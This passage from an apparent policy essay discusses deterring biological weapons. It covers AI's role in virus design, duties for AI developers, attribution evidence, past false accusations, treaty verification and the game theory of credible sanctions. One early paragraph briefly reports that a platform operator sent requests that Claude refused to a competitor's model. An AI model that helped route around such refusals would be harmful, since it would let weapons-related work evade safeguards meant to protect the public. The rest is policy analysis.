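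AI is also becoming a normal part of biology, so its use will be increasingly weak evidence of intent. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) describes a small biotech company that used AI to redesign the shell of a harmless virus so that it could carry treatments into the brain. Similar work on another virus could make it more dangerous. He adds that the most important AI tools for this kind of design are not chatbots, so a trigger based on chatbot conversations would miss them. The chikungunya case shows another way to avoid such a trigger, since the platform's operator began sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

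The case for a separate AI trigger starts from a possible gap in the treaty. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the US defence research institute INSS, warns that a ban on weapons can fall short when the weapon is "a workflow of data and design tools" instead of an object. Enemark notes that Article I does not mention research. A government could therefore argue that a design on a computer is neither a germ nor a means of delivery. A declaration that expressly covered using AI to design a weapon would make this excuse harder to use.

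AI companies may also see evidence of a suspicious project while it is still a grant application, long before a satellite could photograph a factory. They will have that evidence only if they look for it and keep records, and the chikungunya platform used a service that stored no data. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, whom Gounder also quotes, credits Anthropic for looking but points out that its efforts were voluntary. No US policy requires companies to test their most advanced models for serious biological risks.

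These arguments support new duties for AI developers better than they support a new offence for weapons makers. Governments could require companies to test their models, keep records for a set time and report suspicious activity. The BWC places obligations on states, so each government would have to put such duties into its own law. Investigators could fairly easily check whether a company had run a test or kept its records, without having to prove intent. The penalty for developing a weapon could then be the same whether or not AI was used.

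### Precise rules and broad standards

Panjabi wants governments to agree on specific, observable triggers and pair each with an action. Under his proposal, evidence that someone without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that once required an expert's judgement should lead to independent testing of models before release. An order to a DNA supplier for a dangerous AI-generated sequence, or an attempt to run one through an automated laboratory, should lead to watermarks and tracing tools in biological design software. Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires should lead to wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. A Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January.

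Panjabi deliberately leaves out a model that answers a dangerous question, because the person asking may be unable to use the answer. His list would therefore raise fewer false alarms than a trigger based on requests. But some of the actions would have to come before their triggers. Without watermarks or tracing, a DNA supplier may be unable to tell that AI produced a sequence, and the order would go unnoticed. All three actions are protective measures, not penalties. The DNA order comes closest to something a government could penalise, since it is a specific act by a customer the supplier can identify. The customer might still be developing a vaccine, so a sensible first response would be to hold the order and ask what it is for.

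The 25 AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) disagreed about whether red lines, or fixed limits, work, but almost all favoured more transparency. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and were about AI that automates AI research, not biology. The team had invited 182 people. One interviewee objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less connected it is to the real danger. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would achieve nothing.

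The objection about concreteness applies to biology when the trigger is a test score, because a model's score on a biology quiz can change without changing how useful the model is to a weapons maker. The objection applies less when the trigger is a weapons programme, since nearly all governments have already agreed on what they want to prevent.

Precise rules are useful because others can check whether someone has broken them. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, which it could establish without settling what the research was for. But people can get round a precise rule, sometimes just by changing their words. Later documents from the chikungunya project described the changes to the virus as a loss of function, although the original proposal had sought to enhance it. A rule that penalised only research labelled "gain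 of function", the usual term for giving an organism new or stronger properties, would not have covered those changes.

A broad standard is harder to evade. In an article by AFCEA, a military communications association, James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research praised the BWC's intent-based definition because it also covers technologies that nobody had thought of when governments wrote it. But under such a standard, a suspect can nearly always offer a peaceful explanation, and a coalition member that wants to keep trading with the suspect has a reason to accept it. A government that expects this will estimate a lower chance of a penalty (q).

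A coalition could use precise rules for mild, early responses and keep the purpose test for severe ones. A flagged DNA order or a developer's missing records would lead to questions, and only a finding that the work had no peaceful justification would lead to heavy sanctions. The coalition could also declare a limited penalty for refusing to answer. Its members could agree that a refusal had happened, even though it would not prove that a weapon existed, because governments also keep legitimate defence secrets.

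## Can a violation be proved well enough to act on?

Before a coalition can impose the heavy sanctions it keeps for weapons work, someone must establish whether a programme exists, whether its purpose is to make weapons, and who is responsible for it. Good evidence on one of these questions can be useless on another. A satellite photograph may show a guarded laboratory without revealing what the staff do there. After an outbreak, doctors may be sure that people have anthrax without knowing whether anyone released it, or who did. Even when investigators find a weapons laboratory, the government may blame a rogue general or a private company.

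Biology makes all three questions harder to answer. *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2026) points out that a state can hide weapons development inside legitimate science, that a weapon's effects may be delayed or ambiguous, and that attribution is often difficult.

### How often suspicion is wrong

Governments have suspected each other of making biological weapons for more than a century, with poor accuracy. In W. Seth Carus's count, only 23 of the 44 countries suspected since 1915 had or probably had a programme, and 18 probably never did.

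The count covers a hundred years of suspicions of very different quality, so it doesn't measure how good any one intelligence service is. It also leaves out any programme that nobody ever suspected.

Suspicion is also hard to dispel. In a presentation on biological threats, the Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the US National Defense University, said it knew of no public report that any country maintained a large biological weapons programme. Yet the United States could not confirm that past illegal programmes had ended, even after direct talks and the voluntary reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange.

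Even a good test produces many false accusations when real violations are rare. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000 biological programmes, of which 5%, or 50, are illicit. Their method catches 80% of the illicit programmes and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones. It therefore raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and misses 10 illicit programmes. Only about 30% of the alarms are correct. The 5% is an assumption, but a plausible one, since perhaps eight states had biological weapons programmes in 1990, about 5% of the UN's members at the time.

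A second source of the same quality helps a great deal, as long as it is independent, meaning that a mistake by one source does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. The table shows what happens if the inspectors accuse a programme only when every source agrees.

| Sources that must agree | Illicit programmes caught (of 50) | Legitimate programmes accused (of 950) | Share of accusations that are right |
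|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Two | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| Three | about 26 | about 1 | 96% |

Each source is eight times as likely to flag an illicit programme as a legitimate one (80% against 10%), so each independent source that flags a programme multiplies the odds of guilt by eight. If the second source only repeats what the first one heard, the probability of guilt stays at 30%. If both sources tend to misread the same harmless equipment, and the second confirms half of the first one's false alarms, about 40% of the accusations are right.

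Requiring two sources also lets more violators go, 18 of the 50 instead of 10. In the formula for deterrence, the chance of identifying a violator (p) falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the chance of blaming an innocent government (f) falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Deterrence depends on the gap between them, which shrinks from 0.70 to 0.63, so the stricter rule would weaken deterrence slightly if nothing else changed. But coalition members should be much more willing to impose sanctions when the accusation is 77% likely to be right than when it is probably wrong. An increase in the chance of a response (q) from 0.30 to 0.34 would more than make up for the loss.

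### What went wrong in past cases

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, and for years outsiders could not prove that it existed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Moscow vastly expanded its work almost as soon as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no means of checking compliance. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a weapons accident. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found that plausible.

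People inside the system did most to expose the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later, Meselson and his colleagues published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, says it took nearly twenty years to attribute the release to a laboratory accident. Yeltsin's admission came after thirteen years, which is still a long time for a state to wait before imposing the consequences it has declared.

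During the same years, the United States made an accusation that has not held up well. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that the Soviet Union and its allies had used fungal toxins in Southeast Asia. Refugees from Laos had described a yellow substance that fell from aircraft and made people ill, which the press called "yellow rain". Early tests for the US government found toxins in a few samples, but other laboratories mostly failed to confirm them. Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were largely pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees, which defecate in swarms. UN investigators reached no firm conclusion. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and some analysts still defend it.

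The doubt about yellow rain was whether an attack had happened at all, and other cases raise the same doubt. Carus (2015) reviewed the literature in *The History of Biological Weapons Use* and found that some supposed uses never took place or are supported only by poor evidence.

In August 1998, less than two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum. The United States alleged that the factory made ingredients for chemical weapons. An agent working for the CIA had secretly collected soil near the plant, and a laboratory found that it contained a compound used to make the nerve agent VX. Critics questioned whether the agent had handled the sample properly and whether the laboratory had mistaken a similar chemical for the compound. Chemists working for the factory's owner later found no trace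 of the compound. In 1999 the United States released the owner's frozen assets after he sued, but American officials did not concede that they had hit the wrong target. One soil sample might have justified demanding an inspection, but it was thin evidence for destroying a factory that made medicines for a poor country.

The false claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003 seemed well confirmed. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and he cited four human sources. Four independent sources as good as those in the table would be right more than 99% of the time. But nearly all the important detail came from one man, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence had questioned but American analysts had not. US military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator. After the invasion,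 American investigators found no mobile weapons laboratories and concluded that two captured trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented his story.

Inspectors had done much better in Iraq a decade earlier. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping access to Iraqi sites. Iraq denied ever making biological weapons, but the inspectors compared suppliers' records with the needs of Iraqi hospitals and found that the country had imported tonnes more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than the hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted to making biological agents, and it revealed more after a senior official defected the next month. So investigators can prove a violation, including its purpose, if they have access, records and time. These inspectors needed four years, in a country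 that had just lost a war and could hardly refuse them entry.

### Who is allowed to investigate

Few governments would accept such inspections today, and the BWC does not require them to. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Cuba used Article V in 1997 to accuse the United States of dropping crop-eating insects on the island, but the members who examined the evidence could not reach a definite conclusion.

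Russia tried both routes in 2022. It alleged that the United States was helping Ukraine to develop biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. A consultation in Geneva that September ended without agreement. In October, Russia became the first country to lodge a complaint under Article VI and asked the Council to set up a commission of all fifteen members to investigate. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had no mandate to look for one. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted for the commission. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

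The complaint deserved to fail on the evidence, but a well-founded one could fail in the same way. Under Article VI, Council members vote on whether to investigate before anyone independent has examined the facts, and the accused country may hold a veto. Still, according to Arms Control Today (2024), the Russian charges helped bring BWC members back to discussing verification after two decades of little progress.

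The UN can also investigate without going through the Council. Under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly established in 1987, any member state can report a suspected chemical or biological attack. The Secretary-General can then send a fact-finding team without a vote, drawing on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The team collects samples, interviews witnesses and reports what it finds.

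The Mechanism covers the use of weapons, so it can't examine a laboratory that has not released anything. The team also needs permission to enter the country. Its investigation may not establish who was responsible, which matters most for a penalty. The team that went to Syria in 2013 had a mandate to determine whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues count three investigations, all into alleged chemical attacks, but seem to leave out several UN missions during the Iran–Iraq War. Nobody has ever used the Mechanism for a suspected biological attack, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that it has no standing technical staff to handle one. They want Congress to pay for that capacity and to extend the Mechanism to outbreaks of unknown origin. The extension would help because nobody may know in the first weeks of a biological attack that it is one.

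### Tracing an attack to its source

Once an outbreak has begun, scientists can study the germ itself. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say this requires early samples, a clear record of how the disease emerged and spread, and reference data for telling whether someone has engineered the germ. Police want to preserve samples as evidence, while doctors want to share them quickly to save lives, so officials have to settle in advance who gets which samples.

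Genetic engineering can leave traces that point to a laboratory. Researchers have habits in how they join pieces of DNA and which standard parts they use, and AI systems can learn to recognise those habits. In a 2020 competition, a machine-learning system identified the correct laboratory for 81.9% of engineered plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely use.

That accuracy is impressive, but it would not be enough to justify sanctions. Nearly one answer in five was wrong, and a system that picks from a list can only name laboratories whose work appears in its training data. The laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs are largely missing from the public collections. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues estimate that the datasets would have to grow ten to a hundred times to cover them. A secret weapons laboratory would be unlikely to share its designs, so it might not be in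 the data at all, and the system could then attribute its germ to an innocent laboratory with similar design habits.

The technology is also far from ready. Two of the five capabilities that the Belfer Center report considers essential for the United States do not exist: spotting signatures that match no known germ, and quickly combining health, police and intelligence data. Routine germ detection exists only in fragments, and methods for recognising laboratory-made or AI-made germs are at an early stage. Cooperation with foreign partners is getting worse, partly because the United States has left the World Health Organization. In 2025 the federal government also withdrew $11.4 billion from state and local public health, some of which paid for the monitoring that would reveal an unusual outbreak. A court has blocked part of the cuts.

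In the collection that Paxton and Yassif introduce, Gregory Lewis, a former Oxford biosecurity researcher, estimates that effective attribution would reduce expected biological weapons activity worldwide by 10% to 25%. He supposes that about half of the attraction of these weapons is the chance to attack in secret, and that good attribution could remove at most half of that, which gives the 25%. The 10% figure would follow if attribution removed only a fifth of the attraction of secrecy.

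Gregory Lewis says he is speculating. He has no data on how much secrecy matters to governments, and secret programmes leave few reliable records that could show it. If secrecy made up a fifth of the attraction instead of half, the same reasoning would give a maximum of 10%. The estimate also assumes effective attribution, which does not exist yet.

The reasoning behind the number is more solid. Attribution can deter only an attacker who wants to stay hidden, so it does little against a government that wants its enemies to know about its weapon, or a terrorist group that claims responsibility. Gregory Lewis therefore expects more from intelligence that uncovers secret programmes, because even a government that plans to reveal a weapon usually has to hide it while building it. He also thinks imperfect forensics can deter somewhat, since disguising a weapon's origin may make it more expensive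 or less effective.

He also argues that the United States can retaliate on evidence it never publishes, as long as its own leaders are convinced. A weaker victim has to persuade others, so it needs better evidence and has to show more of it. A coalition is in the same position, even with the United States as a member, because every member has to explain to its own public why it is giving up trade. But publishing the evidence may expose an informant, and the next attacker can learn from it what investigators are able to detect. Gregory Lewis suggests demonstrating some abilities and keeping others secret.

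The most dangerous error is to be fooled by a false flag, an attack carried out so that another party gets blamed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn that attackers may use false flags in hybrid warfare, which mixes military and covert methods. They add that it's unclear whether AI will make it possible to mask a germ's genetic traces. Gregory Lewis notes that turning two rivals against each other would be hard because it takes both complete concealment and convincing misdirection. But a government that only wants to avoid military intervention may need just a barely plausible denial.

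Pre-declared consequences could make false-flag attacks more tempting. If a coalition has promised severe sanctions against whoever releases a biological weapon, anyone who can frame a rival for an attack can get the coalition to punish that rival. Framing works better when the sanctions are more automatic. A coalition could protect itself by treating a genetic match only as a reason to investigate, and requiring a different kind of evidence, such as intercepted orders or a witness, before imposing a penalty.

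### What AI company records could prove

As evidence, records from AI companies have different weaknesses from soil samples or defectors' testimony. A log can show which account asked for help with a task, when it asked, and how the model responded. It may not reveal the user's purpose, which Anthropic could not determine in any of its five cases.

A log also cannot establish who sat at the keyboard or whether anyone did the experiment. Someone using a stolen account could even cast suspicion on its owner. There may be no log at all, because a government can download a model whose weights are public and run it on its own computers.

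Logs would probably be most useful for testing a government's story. If a state denied any work on a certain virus, but its military institute had spent months asking a model about it, the denial would look false. The government might still have had a peaceful reason for the work, but it would have to explain the denial. Logs could also serve as the second source in the earlier calculation, as long as they were independent of the first. An analyst who has already seen a worrying intelligence report may read ordinary questions as sinister, in which case the log adds much less evidence than it seems to.

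An accused government would also ask why it should believe an American company. The company could let experts from neutral countries examine the original records. It could also regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with an outside body, so that anyone could check later whether the company had altered them. The fingerprint would rule out a forgery made after the accusation, but it would not prove that the records were originally accurate.

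*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of independent sources to AI, describing six largely separate ways to check whether a country is keeping an agreement: security features inside AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A country that cheated would have to evade all six to avoid detection. The methods that rely on chips still need a lot of research.

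Baker and colleagues designed the system for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and designing a germ may take far less computing. The methods that rely on people would carry over to biology more easily, and Pasechnik's defection shows what one insider can reveal. Baker and colleagues also mention a way to act without complete proof. In nuclear arms control, inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or an agreement can make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would support a penalty for refusing to answer a coalition's questions.

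### The American plan to verify with AI

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can ...". The offer was unexpected because in 2001 the United States had refused to support a verification plan that BWC members had negotiated for years. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). NTI also welcomed it, but warned that peaceful and hostile biology are difficult to tell apart.

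Some specialists think this difficulty makes true verification impossible, and Fluegel found none who believed that AI alone could solve it. In the NTI collection, Clarisse Bertherat and her co-authors list public sources that might contain signs of a weapons programme, including scientific papers, company purchases, social media posts and reports of strange outbreaks. AI could still help by sifting this material, which is more than human analysts can read. Bertherat and her co-authors doubt that any of these sources could prove a violation by itself.

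Searching more widely also raises the share of alarms that are false. The earlier example assumed that one programme in twenty was illicit. If a system scanned everything that biologists publish and only one project in a thousand was illicit, the same 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate would make fewer than one alarm in a hundred correct. Such a system could suggest where to look but could not justify a penalty.

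The obstacle is also political. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification regime that the treaty's members have not agreed to, and they have not agreed to one. Fluegel saw no further American action by early December 2025. Later that month, the working group on strengthening the treaty ended its session without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the August 2026 session produced only a brief procedural report, and that the treaty's support staff circulated another draft of the main text six days after it closed. More than a year after Trump's speech, the treaty still had no means of verification.

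Even a working system would have to earn the trust Trump promised. Bertherat and her co-authors expect states hostile to the West to reject signs of a weapons programme that Western organisations found in public data, and an American AI system's findings would probably be rejected too. They argue that governments would have to test the methods themselves and that the analysts would have to come from many regions.

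## Why would a state believe the threat?

Even if every member of a coalition accepts the proof of a violation, the coalition still has to impose the penalty it announced, and by then this may no longer be in its interest. Sanctions reduce the members' own trade, and no penalty can undo the violation. A government that expects this may treat the announcement as a bluff.

### The choice after the violation

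The problem can be modelled as a game with two players and two moves. A would-be violator moves first and either abstains or violates. If it violates, the enforcer either punishes it or does nothing. Assume for now that everyone knows who is responsible, so that only the enforcer's willingness is in doubt. As in the earlier example, the violator gains 10 units from a violation and loses 100 if punished. The enforcer loses 20 units from the violation. If it imposes the penalty, it loses another 8 units in trade but gains 3 from slowing the violator's programme.

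| What happens | Violator's payoff | Enforcer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The violator abstains | 0 | 0 |
| It violates and the enforcer does nothing | 10 | −20 |
| It violates and the enforcer punishes it | −90 | −25 |

Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. Once the violation has happened, the enforcer gets −25 if it punishes and −20 if it doesn't, so it does nothing. The violator foresees this and violates, because it gets 10 by violating and 0 by refraining. The enforcer ends up with −20, although it would have had 0 if the violator had believed the threat. Announcing the penalty changes none of these numbers, and a government that didn't intend to punish anyone could make the same announcement.

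Punishing is worth only 5 units less to the enforcer than doing nothing. If anything raises the value of punishing, or lowers the value of doing nothing, by more than 5, the enforcer will prefer to punish. The violator then expects −90 from violating and 0 from abstaining, so it abstains, and the enforcer never has to impose the sanctions.

In practice the violator doesn't know the enforcer's payoffs, so it has to estimate the chance of a response (q). If the violator is sure to be identified, the threat deters it when it thinks q is above 10/100, or 0.1. A government that thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the enforcer cares more about biological weapons than about trade should therefore hold back.

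The 3 units the coalition gains by punishing depend on when it acts. If it catches a programme early, sanctions might stop the weapon from being finished, and that benefit alone could exceed the 8 units of lost trade. An early trigger therefore makes a threat more believable, but it also forces the coalition to act when the evidence is weakest.

### Changing the enforcer's choice

An enforcer may later face other would-be violators, who will have seen how it responded this time. Suppose that leaving one violation unpunished makes another more likely, and that the next would also do 20 units of harm. Punishing now is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that later violation by more than 25 percentage points, because a quarter of 20 is 5. If the next violation were ten years away, a leader who cares half as much about harm that distant would need a reduction of 50 points. Biological weapons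 programmes rarely come to light, so many leaders could expect the next case to arise under a successor.

In theory, even repetition can fail to make a threat credible. If everyone knows which violation will be the last, the enforcer has no reason to punish it, since there are no later ones to deter. Punishing the violation before it to build a reputation is then pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier violation. The economist Reinhard Selten called this the chain-store paradox in 1978, after a chain store that threatens a price war against each new competitor. People don't seem to reason this way. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment in which paid volunteers played a similar game over several rounds. Threats that cost nothing to make still deterred challengers in the early rounds, and defenders who had issued a threat became more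 eager to fight. A laboratory game has small stakes and leaves out domestic opposition, such as objections from a trade ministry, but the result suggests that threats can commit the speaker a little even when the theory predicts they will have no effect.

A government can also hand the decision to a body with different incentives. A sanctions board whose only job is to apply the coalition's rules does not lose an export industry when it imposes a penalty. But national customs officers and banks would have to carry out the board's orders, and a government that regrets delegating can tell them not to.

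An automatic procedure such as snapback starts sanctions on a set date unless members vote to stop them, whereas an ordinary promise requires supporters to win a vote first. If stopping the sanctions in public would cause a leader 6 units of political trouble, this outweighs the shortfall of 5, and the penalty goes ahead. A penalty based on a mistaken accusation also becomes harder to stop, so automatic procedures suit penalties that the coalition can easily reverse.

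During the Cold War, the Western troops in West Berlin were far too few to hold off the Soviet army, but they made the American promise to defend the city more believable. An attack would have killed Americans, and a president would have found it hard to do nothing. Strategists call such troops a tripwire. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in 2021 that small tripwire forces often fail to deter, because an attacker may win before help arrives and the deaths of a few soldiers may not lead a president to go to war.

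A secret laboratory is even less likely to trigger a tripwire, because its staff never have to get past anyone's soldiers. Each member of a coalition could instead deposit money that it would lose if it failed to impose an agreed penalty. In the example, any deposit above 5 units would be enough. Someone would still have to rule that the member had failed, and keep the money even if the member objected.

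Some threats are too dangerous for a sane leader to carry out on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling proposed "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state takes a step, such as moving its forces close to a rival's, that raises the risk of a war neither side wants. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 units in a war and gain 20 by getting its way. It would never choose war, but it might accept a 1% risk of war, which is an expected loss of 10 units. The rival faces the same risk and can end it by giving way.

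An August 2026 essay in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, recommends Schelling's idea for deterring a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The idea fits biological weapons poorly. Sanctions do not usually slide out of control, so they leave little to chance. A military crisis might get out of control, but a violator that already has a weapon could then use it.

### Do public threats bind leaders?

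Leaders might also punish a violator because their own voters would punish them for backing down. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) called this domestic punishment an audience cost. In his model, two leaders confront each other in public, and each can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Audience costs grow as the confrontation goes on. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so Fearon expected that democracies could signal their intentions more credibly than dictatorships.

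*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) puts the idea into a game much like the one above. Leader A threatens Leader B over something worth 1. If B resists, A must either fight or back down. Suppose fighting is worth −0.4 to A. If backing down is worth −0.5 because voters would be furious, A fights, and B should take the threat seriously. If voters would only grumble and backing down is worth −0.2, A is bluffing. Whether B should believe the threat therefore depends on how voters would react if A backed down, and scholars disagreed about this. Some thought voters would not mind a failed bluff, and others thought they might even reward a leader for trying.

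History is a poor guide to the size of audience costs, the disapproval leaders face at home when they make a threat and don't carry it out. If leaders fear a backlash, they avoid empty threats in the cases where it would be worst, so historians seldom see the worst backlashes. Michael Tomz, a political scientist at Stanford, avoided this problem with a survey experiment, reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). In 2004, he had 1,127 American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out. In the other, the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33% of those whose president had stayed out. The audience cost was 16 percentage points, with a margin of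 uncertainty from 10 to 22.

In early 2023, researchers repeated Tomz's experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each country. Leaders who made an empty threat lost support in all seven countries, though the average loss was about half of what Tomz had found.

Politicians seem to expect this reaction. In 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed 75 members of the British House of Commons, 47 of whom took part in a version of the experiment. Of those who heard about a prime minister's empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% when the prime minister had stayed out. The sample was small, so the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points.

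The politicians were less sure that democracies have an advantage. When asked who was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose a democratic leader, 32% chose a dictator and 22% saw no difference. Some pointed out that a dictator depends on looking strong, has nobody to share the blame with and may be killed after losing power. A democratic coalition therefore shouldn't assume its promises look firmer than a dictator's.

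It is less clear what voters are punishing. A president who makes an empty threat has both threatened force and broken a promise, and some voters may object mainly to the threat. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, separated the two by adding a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Comparing this president with one who stays out shows how much voters punish belligerence, and comparing him with one who backs down shows how much they punish inconsistency. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. The 2023 study made a similar comparison in its seven countries and found that the effect of belligerence varied in direction and averaged about zero, because hawks tended to reward it and doves to punish it.

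Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, tested the reverse case by asking whether voters would punish a leader who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, as they should if they simply disliked broken promises. Voters did, though less than they punished a leader who backed out. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a replication run in the summer of 2021, found that voters punished only backing out. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) raises the possibility that voters think a leader who backs down is incompetent and care less about the country's reputation than is assumed in the theory.

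The reason voters punish a leader matters for a coalition deciding whether to declare a penalty. If voters dislike weakness, they might punish a leader for ignoring a biological weapons programme whether or not anyone had declared a penalty, so the declaration would add little.

Even a real audience cost binds a leader only if following through would lose them less support than backing down. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, criticises Tomz's first study for measuring what leaders lose by backing down but not what they would lose by going to war. The same comparison applies to sanctions. A leader who would lose five points of approval by dropping sanctions, but eight by keeping them because they raise prices, will drop them.

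Researchers can also estimate audience costs from how states behave. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) fits a model of repeated disputes to the historical record to estimate these costs for 125 countries. A free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and old rivalries all affected the estimates. Higher audience costs made a country more willing to start a dispute, because its opponent could expect it to stand firm, but they also discouraged others from starting one against it. On balance, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco expect higher costs to bring more peace. The estimates depend on the model, which assumes that leaders behave as the theory predicts.

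Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Leaders avoided threats that would limit their later choices. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than whether it matched what the leader had said, and they worried about national honour even when nobody had made a threat. The dictators who were threatened also did not seem to reason as audience cost theory requires.

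Their discussion of an older crisis shows how easy it is to mistake public anger for an audience cost. In 1898 Britain confronted France over Fashoda, a fort on the Nile. The British public was already incensed and demanding action before the government published its tough diplomatic letters, which seemed to commit it to its position. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, had been more flexible than his voters, and their anger explains why he took a hard line, whether or not he felt bound by his own words.

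These findings don't flatly contradict the experiments. Researchers tell survey participants plainly that the president broke a promise, whereas in a real crisis the president can explain why. In an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which Snyder and Borghard describe, audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information that made backing down wise. In a biological weapons case, a leader would have plenty of such information to cite, such as a dissenting laboratory's view or a new explanation from the accused government, and voters could hardly check either.

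Pre-declared consequences also differ from the threats this research usually studies. Snyder and Borghard note that audience-cost theory generally concerns threats made during a crisis, not commitments made long before. Most of the experiments concern military force, not trade. A declaration on biological weapons might be ten years old and made by a rival party by the time someone violates it, so a new leader could drop it and blame the predecessor. Writing the penalty into national law would help, because a later leader would have to repeal or waive it in public.

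### Does backing down hurt a state later?

If voters won't hold a leader to a threat, fear for the country's reputation abroad might. Daryl Press, a political scientist, argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that this fear is largely misplaced. He studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin around 1960, and over Cuba in 1962. The leaders considered whether an opponent had the power to act and enough at stake to want to, and gave very little weight to whether it had kept its word before. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as the years went by because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

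Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo reached a different conclusion in a 2015 article, *Revisiting Reputation*. Using statistics on military disputes over nearly two centuries, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than states that had stood firm. They also criticised studies like Press's for looking only at crises that had already begun. If reputation works, its main effect comes earlier, when a government decides whether to start a crisis. The states with the firmest reputations may hardly appear in a study of crises, because few dared to challenge them.

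Press's evidence is about judgements during a crisis, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's is about which states get challenged in the first place, so both can be right. A consequence declared in advance has to work before a crisis begins, so Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's evidence bears on it more directly. But that evidence is only a correlation, and states that back down may have hidden weaknesses that also attract challengers. A reputation earned in border clashes also may not make a threat to sanction a laboratory more credible.

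Scott Sagan's *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000) lists five things that make a threat credible: the interests at stake, the damage the target could do in return, the leader's general reputation for toughness, the legitimacy of the response, and the harm from not following through. Only the last depends on having made a threat. To be believed, a coalition could therefore work on the other four, for instance by finding new suppliers for goods it buys from likely violators. This would reduce the 8 units of lost trade in the game, and the violator could see the coalition doing it.

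A threat to punish misuse may have particular legitimacy in biology. In the collection that Paxton and Yassif introduce, Michelle Bentley argues that policymakers have neglected the taboo against biological weapons, the revulsion that most people feel towards them, and should write it into formal policy. A government would probably face less criticism abroad for punishing a violation of this taboo than for punishing an ordinary treaty breach, and it might face more for doing nothing.

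### Who bears the cost?

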